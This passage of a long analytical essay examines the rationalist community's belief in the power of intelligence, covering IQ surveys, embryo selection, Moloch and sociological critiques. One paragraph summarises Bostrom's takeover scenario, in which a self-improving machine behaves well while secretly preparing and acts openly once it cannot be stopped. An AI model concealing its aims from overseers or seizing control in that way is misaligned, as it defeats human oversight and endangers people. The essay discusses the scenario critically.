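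He acknowledged that the gathering was "an incredibly cherry-picked sample", because its organisers were the kind of people who would think of inviting him, and that he had never been to any other kind of elite gathering. He guessed that what set executives apart was the ability to work without anyone above them to take over if things went wrong, which is not obviously a matter of intelligence. He concluded only that there is a lot more cream at the top than most people will admit in writing.

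Some readers agreed from experience, including a former congressional intern and someone from a top management consultancy. Others questioned the method. Robin Hanson said Yudkowsky was relying almost entirely on an intuitive sense of who was "sparkly". Hanson noted that people at the top are good at impressing others, and asked whether they were more productive by some other measure. Another reader added that companies choose chief executives partly for their ability to seem clever and inspiring. If Yudkowsky was impressed by the same things as boards of directors, his impression added no independent evidence.

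Yudkowsky acknowledged the next day that this was a serious point, but he kept his view. He said that Jurvetson couldn't have faked his knowledge of biology, and that the researchers Yudkowsky had talked to about mathematics couldn't have faked the mathematics. That is a good answer about those particular people, but it doesn't help much with a roomful of executives who had only talked quickly and well.

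Other commenters brought up the halo effect, the tendency to assume that attractive or successful people have other good qualities. Success might also produce the sparkle, since status and approval make people confident. Yudkowsky himself remarked that the men at the gathering were noticeably taller than average, which suggested to him that something besides competence was involved. A reader replied that height does correlate with intelligence, but only at about 0.2. At that correlation, men two standard deviations above average in intelligence would average only about an inch taller than other men.

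Survivorship bias is a separate problem, because the hedge-fund traders at a party are those whose funds have not collapsed, and equally clever people whose funds did collapse are not there to make an impression. Yudkowsky published the essay on 27 September 2008, during a financial crisis, and one reader thought it an odd moment to praise the people who ran finance. Another observed that the senior planners of the Soviet economy might have seemed just as impressive. Their problem was that nobody at the top of such a large organisation gets accurate information from below, however clever they are.

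Even a perfect measure of the guests' intelligence would not have settled the personal claim. Imagine a city of a million adults, 10,000 of whom are in the top 1% for intelligence. Half of the city's 100 chief executives come from that group. People in the top 1% would then be fifty times as common among the executives as in the city as a whole. Yet only 50 of the 10,000, or one in 200, would be running a company. Yudkowsky's observations, if accurate, show that people at the top tend to be intelligent, but to show that intelligence got them there, he would also have had to count the intelligent people who weren't invited.

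In *The Level Above Mine* he says that people can't tell apart levels of ability too far above their own, and in *Competent Elites* he suggests that this may be why journalists don't report on the sparkle. This theory makes his judgement hard to check, because it could also explain why someone else met the same executives and found them ordinary.

### Tiny differences that decide everything

In May 2008 Yudkowsky described the distance between the village idiot and Einstein as tiny. In his writing that September, whether someone was on Jaynes's level or one below it seemed to determine what they could hope to achieve. He finished the series with *Above-Average AI Scientists*, in which he recalls telling a would-be colleague with a master's degree in chemistry that he had no hope of contributing. He also puts an average engineer "at least six levels higher" than natural selection. A reader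 commented on the post to ask what had happened to the small gap.

The two positions are compatible up to a point, because small differences can decide a contest among people who are nearly equal. The runners in an Olympic final may finish within a fifth of a second of one another, and one of them still wins the gold medal, though a cheetah would beat them all. Yudkowsky made a similar point to readers who disliked his diagram. He said that if a virus killed enough of the cleverest people, the next generation would still have physicists, some of whom would otherwise have managed a McDonald's. On that view, the top jobs go to whoever ranks highest, and the absolute level of intelligence matters less than it seems.

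But if people rise because they are slightly ahead of their rivals, we can learn little from their success about how much power a given amount of intelligence can bring, and executives are no evidence about superintelligence. That reconciliation doesn't fit *The Level Above Mine* either. An unsolved problem in AI doesn't get easier because all the other researchers are worse, so Yudkowsky must have meant that a small step up in ability can make an impossible problem solvable. That may well be true, but if so, how close two minds are on a scale of brain design is a poor guide to how close they are in what they can do, as Hofstadter's objection implied.

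An enthusiast can use this point to argue the other way. If a few small design changes separate Einstein from the village idiot, and not many more separate the idiot from a chimpanzee, then small improvements have twice produced enormous gains, and a machine might make many such improvements. This is probably the best way to reconcile the two sets of essays. Like Good's argument, it assumes that later improvements will help as much as earlier ones did.

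Four months earlier, Yudkowsky had given a quite different account of great achievement in *Einstein's Superpowers* (May 2008). He wrote that geniuses are rare, "but not all that rare", and that most of them never do anything important. He suspected that this is because they don't choose an important problem, find a new way into it, or keep at it for years without support from society, rather than because they lack innate brilliance. This is close to what Terman and Oden found when they compared the most and least successful of their high-scoring children. Yudkowsky also thought that anyone who met the young Einstein would have noticed no aura of destiny, which is hard to reconcile with his later essay, where he judges people's level by their aura.

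### From essays to books

Nick Bostrom begins *Superintelligence* (2014) by comparing humans with gorillas. Humans have weaker muscles but cleverer brains, so the survival of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. He argues that human survival could come to depend on a machine in the same way. The comparison resembles the "Squishy Things", but Bostrom focuses on the species that loses out to a more intelligent one. He also reprints a version of Yudkowsky's scale, with the village idiot and Einstein next to each other.

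Bostrom added an account of how a machine might use its intelligence to gain control. He assessed machines by their ability at six tasks: improving their own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He thought IQ was useless for this purpose, since nobody would know what a machine with an IQ of 6,455 could do. A machine that was good enough at one of the six tasks had what he called a cognitive superpower. In his takeover story, programmers build a machine that becomes better than they are at improving it. It uses that ability to acquire the other five superpowers, prepares in secret while behaving well, and acts openly only once nobody can stop it.

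This improves on the 2007 essay, in which Yudkowsky made charisma part of intelligence by definition. Bostrom treats persuasion as a separate skill that a machine might or might not have, so critics can dispute it separately. But his main reason to expect all six skills in one machine is that a machine with the first could give itself the rest, so his argument relies heavily on an intelligence explosion. He also thought the gap between a superintelligence and a human might be more like the gap between a human and a beetle than the gap between a clever person and an ordinary one.

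Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) begins, like the 2007 essay, with intelligence as humanity's special power. The book defines intelligence as the ability to predict what will happen and to steer towards a chosen outcome. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that markets also predict and steer, so the definition covers things that nobody would call a mind. The review adds that a weather model able to run its own experiments would make better forecasts but still wouldn't control the weather. *Book Review*, a largely sympathetic post on LessWrong, notes that people spend most of their time predicting by habit and do much less deliberate steering than one might think.

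In the 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares repeat Yudkowsky's 2007 remark that charisma doesn't come from the kidneys, and their idea of intelligence now includes the skill with which a soldier aims a rifle. The biggest change is in the argument's purpose. In 2007 Yudkowsky was trying to convince people that intelligence could cure ageing and cancer. By 2025 the power of intelligence was only the first of three premises for expecting extinction. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* sets them out: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail.

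Yudkowsky has also dropped the ranking of people, and events gave him a reason to. In 2008 he thought that most of the people trying to build general AI were too ordinary to succeed, and that none of them was dangerous individually. He worried only that "the mob of them" could learn from one another's partial successes and accumulate tricks until something worked. The AI systems that he and Soares warn about came from large companies, whose engineers grow them by training and don't fully understand the result.

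## How did the belief shape what the community valued and did?

In *Competent Elites*, Yudkowsky judged people's ability by the impression they made on him. LessWrong soon began asking for IQ scores in its reader surveys. The average was about 146 in 2009, 140 in 2011 and 138.7 in 2012. One reader calculated that the average was falling by about two points a year, and a commenter warned that the site's culture might die if this continued. But the decline then slowed, and the average was 138.25 in 2014 and 137.4 in 2024.

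### How intelligent are rationalists?

Only 382 of 1,195 survey respondents (32%) gave an IQ in 2012, and *2014 Survey Results* reports 472 answers from 1,503 people (31%). People with high scores have more reason to remember and share them. If the third who answered average 138 and everyone else averages 125, the average for all respondents is about 129.

Alexander defended the number in *2012 Survey Results* by comparing it with other tests. Respondents' scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, converted to average IQs of 144 and 143. A free online test that 378 people took gave an average of 126. Alexander trusted that test least, and concluded that the average was somewhere in the 130s.

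He later compared his readers with outsiders. *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017) reports an average self-reported IQ of 138.5 among Slate Star Codex readers, from a survey with 5,500 responses. About a hundred people he paid to take a similar survey online averaged 111. Paid online workers ought to be fairly ordinary, so their average suggested that people overstate their IQs, but the gap between the groups suggested that his readers were still unusually intelligent.

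By 2024 Alexander thought 138 was too high for LessWrong's average IQ. In *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs*, he used data from Spencer Greenberg, whose website Clearer Thinking had given cognitive tests to about 3,700 people. Those who reported an earlier IQ score claimed an average of 131 but averaged 114 on Greenberg's tests. Claimed and tested scores correlated at 0.54, so people who claimed higher scores tended to test higher, but claimed scores above about 140 were unrelated to tested ones. Alexander suspected that most people were repeating inflated results from bad online tests. He had also learned that the popular table for converting SAT scores to IQs was wrong. He lowered his estimate to about 128.

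A LessWrong post, *The average rationalist IQ is about 122*, applies Greenberg's findings more strictly. It estimates the 2014 average in two ways:

- Respondents reported an average IQ of 138. Greenberg's volunteers had overstated theirs by 17 points, and 138 minus 17 is 121.
- The median SAT score was 1490, which is 2.42 standard deviations above the national average. SAT scores and IQ correlate at about 0.8, so the post expects these people's IQs to be 0.8 × 2.42, or 1.94, standard deviations above average, which is 129. It then subtracts 6 points, because volunteers who remembered their SAT scores had tested 6 points above Greenberg's whole sample. That leaves 123.

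Commenters criticized the multiplication by 0.8. It makes sense for a group selected by SAT score, because some of those people will have scored high partly by luck. LessWrong doesn't select its readers that way. If it attracts people of high general ability, who then do well on every test, there is no reason to multiply their scores by 0.8, and the estimate rises to about 130. Another commenter doubted Greenberg's scale, which assumes that his volunteers were exactly as intelligent as other people with the same education.

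The 17-point correction may not carry over to LessWrong either. About 150 LessWrong readers named a reputable test, and they reported slightly higher scores than everyone else. A true average anywhere from 120 to 130 seems possible. An IQ of 120 is in the top 9% of the population, 130 is in the top 2%, and the reported 138 is in the top 0.6%.

### Ability as luck

Some readers found the talk of intelligence painful. One commented on Alexander's blog that they felt like "pond scum", and asked how anyone without much intelligence could stay sane in a culture that prized it above everything else. Alexander answered with *The Parable Of The Talents* (2015), in which he argued that innate ability is a reason for compassion.

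Alexander noticed that people who sympathise with the overweight tend to say that weight is biological, and people who sympathise with the poor tend to say that poverty comes from accidents of birth. Their harsher opponents say that both groups should try harder. But on intelligence, the sympathetic people are the ones who say that anybody can be brilliant with enough effort. Alexander thought they should be consistent. He gave the example of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who grew up in a one-room house in India, taught himself from borrowed books and became one of the greatest mathematicians in history. Most poor Americans have had more schooling than Ramanujan, so if innate ability counted for nothing, they could blame only their own laziness for not matching him.

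Alexander also wrote that at school he won prizes for English essays he had thrown together, but struggled enormously to get a C− in calculus. His younger brother overtook him at the piano almost at once and became a professor of music at 25. Alexander suspected that much of what looked like hard work came from talent, because people enjoy practising when they play beautifully and hate it when they sound terrible.

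Guilt made it urgent for rationalists to know whether success depends on talent or determination. Bostrom had written that a one-year delay in curing ageing would kill more people than live in Canada. Alexander had tried biology research and been bad at it. He reasoned that if success there took only determination, he was letting all those people die, but if it took a talent he lacked, he could be a doctor with a clear conscience and perhaps give money to researchers. He wanted people to stop tying human worth to intelligence, and thought they should do so before a superintelligence made everyone inferior.

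This is a good answer to someone who thinks people fail because they are lazy. But compassion doesn't require ability to be innate. A child held back by lead poisoning or a terrible school is no more to blame than one with unlucky genes, and other people could have prevented the harm. One reader objected that people who attribute everything to ability lose a reason to try. The essay also leaves the ranking of people by intelligence intact. It opens with the claim that eminent scientists in some fields have average IQs of 150 to 160, then explains why those who fall short shouldn't feel bad.

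### Hungarians and worried readers

In May 2017 Alexander wrote about why so many of the Manhattan Project's leading scientists came from Budapest. *The atomic bomb was basically a Hungarian high school science fair project* (2017), a post on another blog, quotes his opening. Physicists on the project joked that Martians had visited the city in the late nineteenth century and left children behind. Alexander considered the city's famous schools, but gave more weight to the fact that nearly all these scientists were Jewish, and to a disputed theory that Ashkenazi Jews have a higher average IQ for partly genetic reasons.

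A modest difference in averages can make a large difference at the extremes. If one group has an average IQ of 110 and another 100, with the usual spread, the share of people above 160 is about fourteen times as large in the first group. This doesn't show whether genes cause a difference in averages. Hungary had given Jews full civil rights only in 1867, so these scientists also belonged to one of the first generations of Hungarian Jews who could freely enter the universities and professions.

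Four months later, Alexander published *Against Individual IQ Worries* (2017) for readers who kept writing to him in despair about their scores. He told them that an individual's score can easily be wrong. Among some 87,000 Scottish children, IQ at eleven correlated with adult IQ at 0.66, so a child who scores 100 may well score 120 as an adult. He wrote that even a perfectly accurate score would predict someone's future status about as weakly as their parents' status does. Some readers analysed their own low scores in detailed statistical terms. In *Also against individual IQ worries*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said their letters reminded him of a talking dog who worries that he isn't articulate enough to deserve all the attention.

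The first reader to comment told Alexander that he had already done too much damage for one article to undo. But Alexander hadn't changed his mind about IQ in general. He ended by urging readers to work on raising it, and to assume that this would have powerful effects on many social problems. The post gives little support for that assumption. If IQ helps people mainly by putting them ahead of rivals for a fixed number of good jobs, raising everyone's IQ by 15 points wouldn't improve anyone's chances of getting one. It would help society only if more intelligent people also did those jobs better or governed themselves better, as the group claim implies.

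### The search for exceptional people

The belief also affected whom rationalists tried to recruit. Yudkowsky thought a small increase in ability could make an impossible problem solvable. If so, one extraordinary researcher may be worth more than any number of competent ones, and it makes sense to look for such people while they are still at school.

In 2012 the Center for Applied Rationality, a charity that teaches reasoning, helped set up SPARC, a free summer programme for teenagers with exceptional mathematical talent. Fiction was another way to reach them. The hero of Yudkowsky's long novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* thinks like a scientist, and 26% of respondents to the 2014 survey had found LessWrong through the book. In 2019 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity, recommended a $28,000 grant to give copies to winners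 of two international mathematics olympiads. They reasoned that people this talented might do a great deal for the long-term future, and that the novel was good at getting such people interested in that future.

Some evidence supports looking for talent among mathematics olympiad medallists. The economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule found that a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad is fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten department. But mathematicians can check a proof, whereas researchers on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI the aims its makers intend, often disagree about what counts as progress. In a LessWrong discussion of how to raise human intelligence, one participant said that a few people are vastly better than everyone else at alignment research, but conceded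 that the differences may be hard for anyone outside that group to judge. Outsiders can't check such a claim, just as Yudkowsky's readers couldn't check his impressions of executives.

Yudkowsky didn't think raw brilliance was enough. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on why he expected AI to kill everyone, he warned against paying famous geniuses from other fields $5 million each and expecting great work on alignment, because they probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties were.

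### Choosing embryos

Other rationalists wanted to create more exceptional people instead of only searching for them. Readers valued intelligence highly. In a 2024 survey, the median amount they said they would pay for five extra IQ points was $20,000.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much parents might gain by choosing among embryos. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos. A laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each one and adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants. The total, called a polygenic score, is a prediction of a trait such as height or IQ. Doctors then implant the embryo with the best score.

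The expected IQ gain from embryo selection depends on how many embryos a couple has and how much the predictions for them differ. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that these predictions have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The better of two random draws from a bell curve is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing between two embryos gains 0.56 × 7.5, or 4.2 points. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 11.5 points, and the best of a hundred gains 18.8 points. Each tenfold increase in embryos therefore adds less than the one before, and few couples have even ten.

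Shulman and Bostrom also considered a much more powerful method, iterated embryo selection. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the best embryos, combine them into new embryos, select again and repeat. This would fit several generations of breeding into a few years. They thought that five rounds of choosing the best of ten might add up to 65 IQ points. When they wrote, nobody could make usable human eggs and sperm this way. The estimate also depends on genetic variants continuing to add to intelligence in combinations that no human has had.

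Even the simpler estimates assumed better predictions than anyone could make. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated that selecting embryos with existing technology would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average, but that the gain for any one child was very uncertain. They also found that in real families with many grown children, the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest.

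Companies began to sell embryo tests that predict IQ. The *Guardian* reported in October 2024 that an American start-up, Heliospect Genomics, was charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos and advertising gains of more than six IQ points. In June 2025 another, Nucleus Genomics, offered to compare up to 20 embryos on many traits, including IQ, for $5,999. A third, Herasight, started selling IQ predictions publicly that summer, and the *Wall Street Journal* found eager customers in Silicon Valley.

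Many geneticists oppose this. Members of the European Society of Human Genetics called the use of polygenic scores on embryos "an unproven, unethical practice" in the title of an article. One problem is that researchers derive the scores by comparing people from different families. Parents who pass on helpful variants often provide a helpful home as well, so a score partly reflects upbringing, which embryos of the same couple would share. It therefore predicts differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. Scores also work worse for people without European ancestry, because most of the data come from Europeans. Selection could still produce a small gain, and better data should increase it, but the more ambitious rationalists want far more than a few IQ points.

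### Smarter people to build safe AI

Yudkowsky has argued that aligning a superintelligence is probably too hard for people as they are now. He wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, and humanity to use the time to make some people much more intelligent so that they can solve the problem. He thinks equally intelligent machines would be far more dangerous than these people, because enhanced humans would start with human feelings and motives, which nobody knows how to give a machine. But more intelligent people might also build dangerous AI sooner. Yudkowsky has also concluded that great intelligence can serve any goal, which gives some reason to worry about enhanced humans too.

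In the LessWrong discussion about raising human intelligence, participants imagined people seven standard deviations above average in a mixture of intelligence, sanity and drive. On a bell curve, that is about one person in 780 billion, which is more people than have ever lived. One participant thought one such person would probably be enough to put humanity on a path to success, and cited Einstein, who found general relativity with less experimental evidence than other physicists would have needed. Another replied that many such people would be needed, as on the Manhattan Project, because even a supergenius has only one pair of hands, can attend to only one thing at a time, and might prefer to work on something else. Einstein also depended on others, since he used geometry that earlier mathematicians had worked out and that a friend, Marcel Grossmann, helped him learn.

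The plan's most immediate difficulty is time. If parents chose an embryo in 2025, the child would turn 20 in about 2046, but the median respondent to LessWrong's 2023 survey expected the Singularity by 2040. Some supporters therefore hope to enhance adults, for example by editing genes in the living brain, but nobody has shown that this can raise intelligence. Without a method that works on adults, the plan depends on halting AI development for decades.

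## Who objected, and how do sociologists and historians explain the belief's appeal?

Within months of LessWrong's launch, some members doubted that better thinking would make them successful. In *Extreme Rationality* (2009), Alexander distinguished the techniques the site taught from the ordinary good sense of an intelligent person who knows some science. He found almost no sign that the techniques had brought anyone money, status or scientific discoveries. When another member asked readers to list the benefits, only a handful replied. Alexander guessed that the correlation between mastering the techniques and succeeding in life was closer to 0.1 than to 1. At a correlation of 0.1, in a town where incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000, someone whose mastery was one standard deviation above average would earn about $2,000 more than average.

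Alexander thought the main obstacle was willpower. He compared it to the ingredient that runs out first in a chemical reaction, because adding more of the other ingredients doesn't help. He tracked his decisions for several days and found that he made fewer conscious ones than he had expected, hardly ever used the techniques, and often ignored his own conclusions. For instance, he wrote the post after deciding that he should be studying.

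He also thought most people reason well enough about business and other things that affect them directly, and save their wild ideas for politics and religion. And many skills don't depend on explicit reasoning. For example, differential equations describe how pool balls move, but people don't become champion pool players by studying calculus.

Alexander was writing about training, and he counted IQ among the many things that affect success. But his point about willpower applies to intelligence too, since people who already know what to do and don't do it gain little from working it out faster. He allowed an exception for someone who could always pick stocks that would rise, who would need only enough willpower to phone a broker. Rationalists expect a superintelligence to have something like that ability, so his argument is much stronger against the claim about people than against the claim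 about machines.

Anna Salamon, who later helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, took up the same puzzle in *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010). She borrowed the example of a man who wants to be the best comedian ever and prepares by watching years of old Garfield cartoons. Salamon thought people fail at their goals because most courses of action don't work, just as an eight-year-old fails a calculus test because most possible answers are wrong. She saw no need for a special explanation, such as a fear of success. In her view, people don't automatically ask what they are trying to achieve, how they would know if they had achieved it, or what has worked for others.

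She guessed that perhaps 5% of people could see the use of such habits once someone pointed them out, and added that people who see their use may still not practice them. Someone can know that the glass floor of a tall building is safe and still be afraid to walk across it. *Humans are not automatically strategic — "inner work" edition* (2026) extends her argument to people trying to improve their emotional lives.

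Salamon was only partly a dissenter. Her basic explanation for human failure was that humans are "only just on the cusp of general intelligence", which implies that a better mind could do much more. One reader wanted to use this point to persuade newcomers to worry about AI. Another complained in exasperation that people were debating how intelligent humans are instead of suggesting ways to improve, something the reader said the self-help community did far better than LessWrong.

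In the same discussion, a reader mentioned using George W. Bush instead of the village idiot at the bottom of Yudkowsky's scale. Someone replied that Bush was a bad choice for an argument that intelligence brings power, because this supposed idiot had been the most powerful man in the world for eight years. A third reader noted that Wikipedia gave Bush an estimated IQ of 125, which would put him in the top 5%.

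The philosopher Magnus Vinding later argued that people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has close ties to the rationalists, tend to "overemphasize smarts". He agreed that intelligence matters and that IQ tests predict achievement, but warned that focusing on it could lead people to neglect other traits, just as someone who thinks only about vitamin C may end up short of other vitamins. He pointed to research which found that intelligent people are about as likely as others to favour arguments for their own side. He also listed conscientiousness, independence of mind and kindness as traits that matter, and thought that people could improve many of these more easily than their IQ.

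Vinding cited a possible explanation from the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who had warned effective altruists about "runaway IQ signaling". Miller had seen bright people in other fields start competing to seem the brightest, for example by using more mathematics than a problem needed, and lose interest in who had contributed most.

A reader objected that Vinding hadn't shown that anyone overrated intelligence, because he hadn't said how highly they rated it or how highly they should. The reader guessed that intelligence and impact correlate at about 0.55 among committed effective altruists, which means intelligence would explain 30% of the variance and the other factors Vinding listed could still matter a lot. Vinding answered that a trait can explain little of the difference between individuals and still determine whether their community succeeds. If everyone in an organisation is equally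 unkind, kindness can't correlate with individual performance, but the organisation may still fail because of the unkindness. A defender of intelligence could likewise argue that in a group where nearly everyone is very clever, intelligence may explain few of the differences between members and still be important to the group's success.

### Clever people in bad systems

In his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Alexander tried to explain why societies end up with results that nobody in them wants. He named the cause Moloch, after a god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand competing fish farms. In clean water each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farmer installs one, each earns $700. But any farmer who then removes the filter saves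 $300, loses only $1, and earns $999.

A more intelligent farmer might notice this sooner, but noticing wouldn't save the lake. Making all thousand farmers more intelligent would help only if it made them better at agreeing to use filters and at punishing cheats. Jones makes roughly that claim about populations with high test scores.

Alexander saw the same trap in arms races, political corruption and scientists' reluctance to adopt better statistical methods. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* disputes his pessimism because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish. It argues that niceness would have a better chance of winning if people were even 5% less selfish. Farmers who cared a little about their neighbours, or about what the neighbours thought of them, might keep their filters.

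Most of *Meditations on Moloch* reads like an argument against the power of intelligence, but Alexander then turns to superintelligence for the solution. He hoped that a single AI with human values would become so much more capable than everyone else that it could permanently suppress all harmful competition. He wrote that a superintelligence would have more than half of all power "pretty much by definition", which assumes that superior intelligence would give a machine that power instead of arguing for it. He also described an absolute monarch as someone who has permanently won every competition. Readers objected that real monarchs depend on generals and officials who might replace them. The same objection would apply to an AI as long as it needed people to carry out its decisions.

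Yudkowsky wrote a book about such traps, *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). In one example, 10,000 houses are for sale in a town called Boomville. Twenty thousand fools believe that prices can only rise, and 10,000 clever fund managers expect a crash. If these were shares, the managers could bet on a fall, which would lower the price. Nobody can place such a bet against an individual house, so the fools keep bidding until half of them give up. The managers can't profit from being right or change the price.

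Yudkowsky used medical research to explain why good ideas go untried. Suppose a cheap treatment would save many lives but bring researchers few citations and funders no prestige. A researcher who wanted only to save lives couldn't get a grant to study it, and a funder with the same motive couldn't find a qualified researcher. Yudkowsky thought that a well-placed altruist can often overcome one fault in a system, but that two together are much harder to overcome. In *Living in an inadequate world*, a chapter of the book, he described people who rush into such problems and fail because they suppose that "they can win just by doing better on the axis they care about". His description fits what critics think is wrong with the belief in intelligence.

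But Yudkowsky also wanted to defend individuals who think they know better than the experts. Aaronson admired the book in his *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, calling its insights into failing bureaucracies "gold". One of Yudkowsky's main examples was his claim that he, though not an economist, had been able to see that the Bank of Japan's policy was costing the country trillions of dollars in growth. Matthew Barnett (2023) disputed this in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*. A reader of Barnett's post concluded that, if Barnett was right, the bank had never carried out the policy Yudkowsky favoured, so events had neither confirmed nor refuted Yudkowsky's judgement.

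### Intelligence as a justification

Critics outside the community have mostly tried to explain why people find the belief attractive. An early and influential attempt was a satire, *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958), by the British sociologist Michael Young. At the time, children in England took an exam at eleven, the eleven-plus, that decided which kind of secondary school they would attend. Young's narrator is a complacent scholar of the 2030s who admires a society that defines merit as IQ plus effort. By about 1990, everyone in this future Britain with an IQ above 125, roughly one adult in twenty, belongs to the ruling class.

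The old aristocrats and their servants knew that the aristocrats owed their position to birth, but the new rulers believe that they deserve everything they have. The people below them have taken test after test and no longer have an excuse for failing. The schools have also taken away the clever working-class children who might once have led a protest. Then the rulers marry one another, their children inherit their advantages, and some of the elite begin to argue for making privilege hereditary again. The narrator is sure that the growing unrest will come to nothing. In a final footnote, his publishers regret that rioters killed him before he could correct the proofs.

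The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought that something like this had already happened. He developed his idea from Max Weber's question about theodicy, an explanation of how a just God can allow suffering. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Sociodicy* (2023), Weber was less interested in God than in how people justify the suffering of the weak and make the privileges of the strong acceptable. Bourdieu called such a justification a sociodicy.

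In his 1978 talk "The Racism of Intelligence", Bourdieu argued that every ruling group needs a reason to believe its position is justified. Modern elites pass on much of their advantage as education, vocabulary and ease with ideas, which children absorb so early that these seem like natural gifts. Schools then test for those qualities and certify the results. Bourdieu (2002) argued in *Education et domination* that school gives privileged people the supreme privilege of not seeing themselves as privileged, and convinces the rest that their own deficiencies explain their results. He refused to debate whether intelligence is innate or acquired, and wanted sociologists to study why people ask the question.

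Bourdieu's theory fits some rationalists, though he wasn't writing about them. Some readers who had done well at school still wrote to Alexander in despair about their test scores. They had accepted the scores as a true measure of themselves, much as Bourdieu would have expected. His refusal to discuss the causes of intelligence is harder to defend. An elite might justify itself with a true claim as easily as with a false one, and only evidence about the causes can show whether the claim is true.

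The philosopher Stephen Cave's "On the Dark History of Intelligence as Domination" (2017) begins with the eleven-plus, an exam his generation of English children sat, and then goes back to the Greeks. Plato wanted philosophers to rule, and Aristotle held that some people reasoned so poorly that they were natural slaves. Later writers said similar things about women and the peoples Europeans conquered. Cave suggests that superintelligence frightens Western men in particular partly because they have long believed that the more intelligent are entitled to rule, and they now imagine being less intelligent than machines.

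Conquerors did credit their victories to their own minds, which is a reason to distrust any winner's account of why he won. The suggestion about fear is more speculative. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would be able to rule, not that it would have any right to, and people could believe this without accepting anything Aristotle said about slaves.

### The argument about eugenics

The most controversial historical argument comes from "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former member of the movement they criticise. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism (improving humans through technology), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously). Gebru and Torres argue that all seven descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and that their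 members have led the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most of what human minds can do. In their view, these members share the old eugenicists' aim of creating superior people, but want to do it through engineering rather than breeding, or to replace people with superior machines. Gebru and Torres also object that nobody can properly test a machine meant to do everything, and would prefer engineers to build systems for specific tasks.

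Historians can document several of the links. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. In a 2002 paper on risks to humanity, Bostrom included "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children, although he expected genetic engineering to arrive before this mattered. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" as a book title to Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and transhumanist. In 2023 Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in a language model, using a definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement. Linda Gottfredson wrote that statement during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, and 51 other researchers signed it.

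These facts show that the same people and ideas kept turning up in both places, but they don't show that eugenics is why companies are building AGI now. There are other good explanations. A machine that could do most paid work would be worth a vast amount of money to investors who had never heard of Huxley. Good's argument about machines that design better machines doesn't depend on any claim about breeding or differences between groups of people.

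In "Unsocial Intelligence" (2024), Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart make a more modest argument that doesn't require a common ancestry. They compared definitions of AGI and found that the definitions conflict because each depends on a choice about which abilities are worth having. One company may define AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work. Under that definition, a machine that could replace accountants would count for more than one that could do a family's unpaid work of comforting a dying relative. Blili-Hamelin and his colleagues think engineers often present these choices as technical, and that many more people should have a say in them.

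That seems right about definitions, including Legg and Hutter's, which counts success at any goal, whether or not the goal is worth pursuing. But a definition can involve a choice of values and still pick out something real. For example, doctors use human values to decide what counts as a poison, but arsenic would kill people however doctors classified it.

Other scholars explain the belief's spread by how the community works. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied AI safety as a culture held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions, in which the same circle of people often produces the ideas, funds the work and judges the results. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), a critical history of Silicon Valley's plans for the future, the science writer Adam Becker describes faith in superintelligence as part of an ideology of salvation through technology, which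 is expected to solve every problem and even overcome death. That description fits Yudkowsky's early hopes well but his later work badly, because he now expects superintelligence to kill everyone and wants governments to stop it.

### What an explanation can prove

Rationalists can reply to all these theories that explaining why people believe something doesn't show it to be false. Assuming that it does is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. If a brewery pays for a study that finds beer harmless, readers have a reason to check the study carefully, but they can't conclude from the funding that beer is harmful. Critics have interests too. A scholar who has built a career on exposing privilege, for example, has a reason to find more of it.

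The reply works for any argument that outsiders can check, such as Good's five steps or a correlation between test scores and income, but less well where the main evidence is somebody's personal impression. Yudkowsky judged a roomful of executives by how much they sparkled, and readers have to take his word for it. They can fairly ask whether a man who had prized intelligence since childhood would see it everywhere among people who impressed him.

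Defenders also accuse Gebru and Torres of guilt by association. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who replied in 2023 to earlier versions of the argument, compared it to a conspiracy theory and pointed out that transhumanism has a long left-wing tradition. The writer Ozy Brennan objected that the TESCREAL label groups people who disagree about nearly everything that matters, including whether anyone should build AGI. Gebru and Torres can answer that people who long for superintelligence and people who dread it share an exaggerated idea of its power. But they would still need to show that the idea is exaggerated, and the history of eugenics can't establish that.

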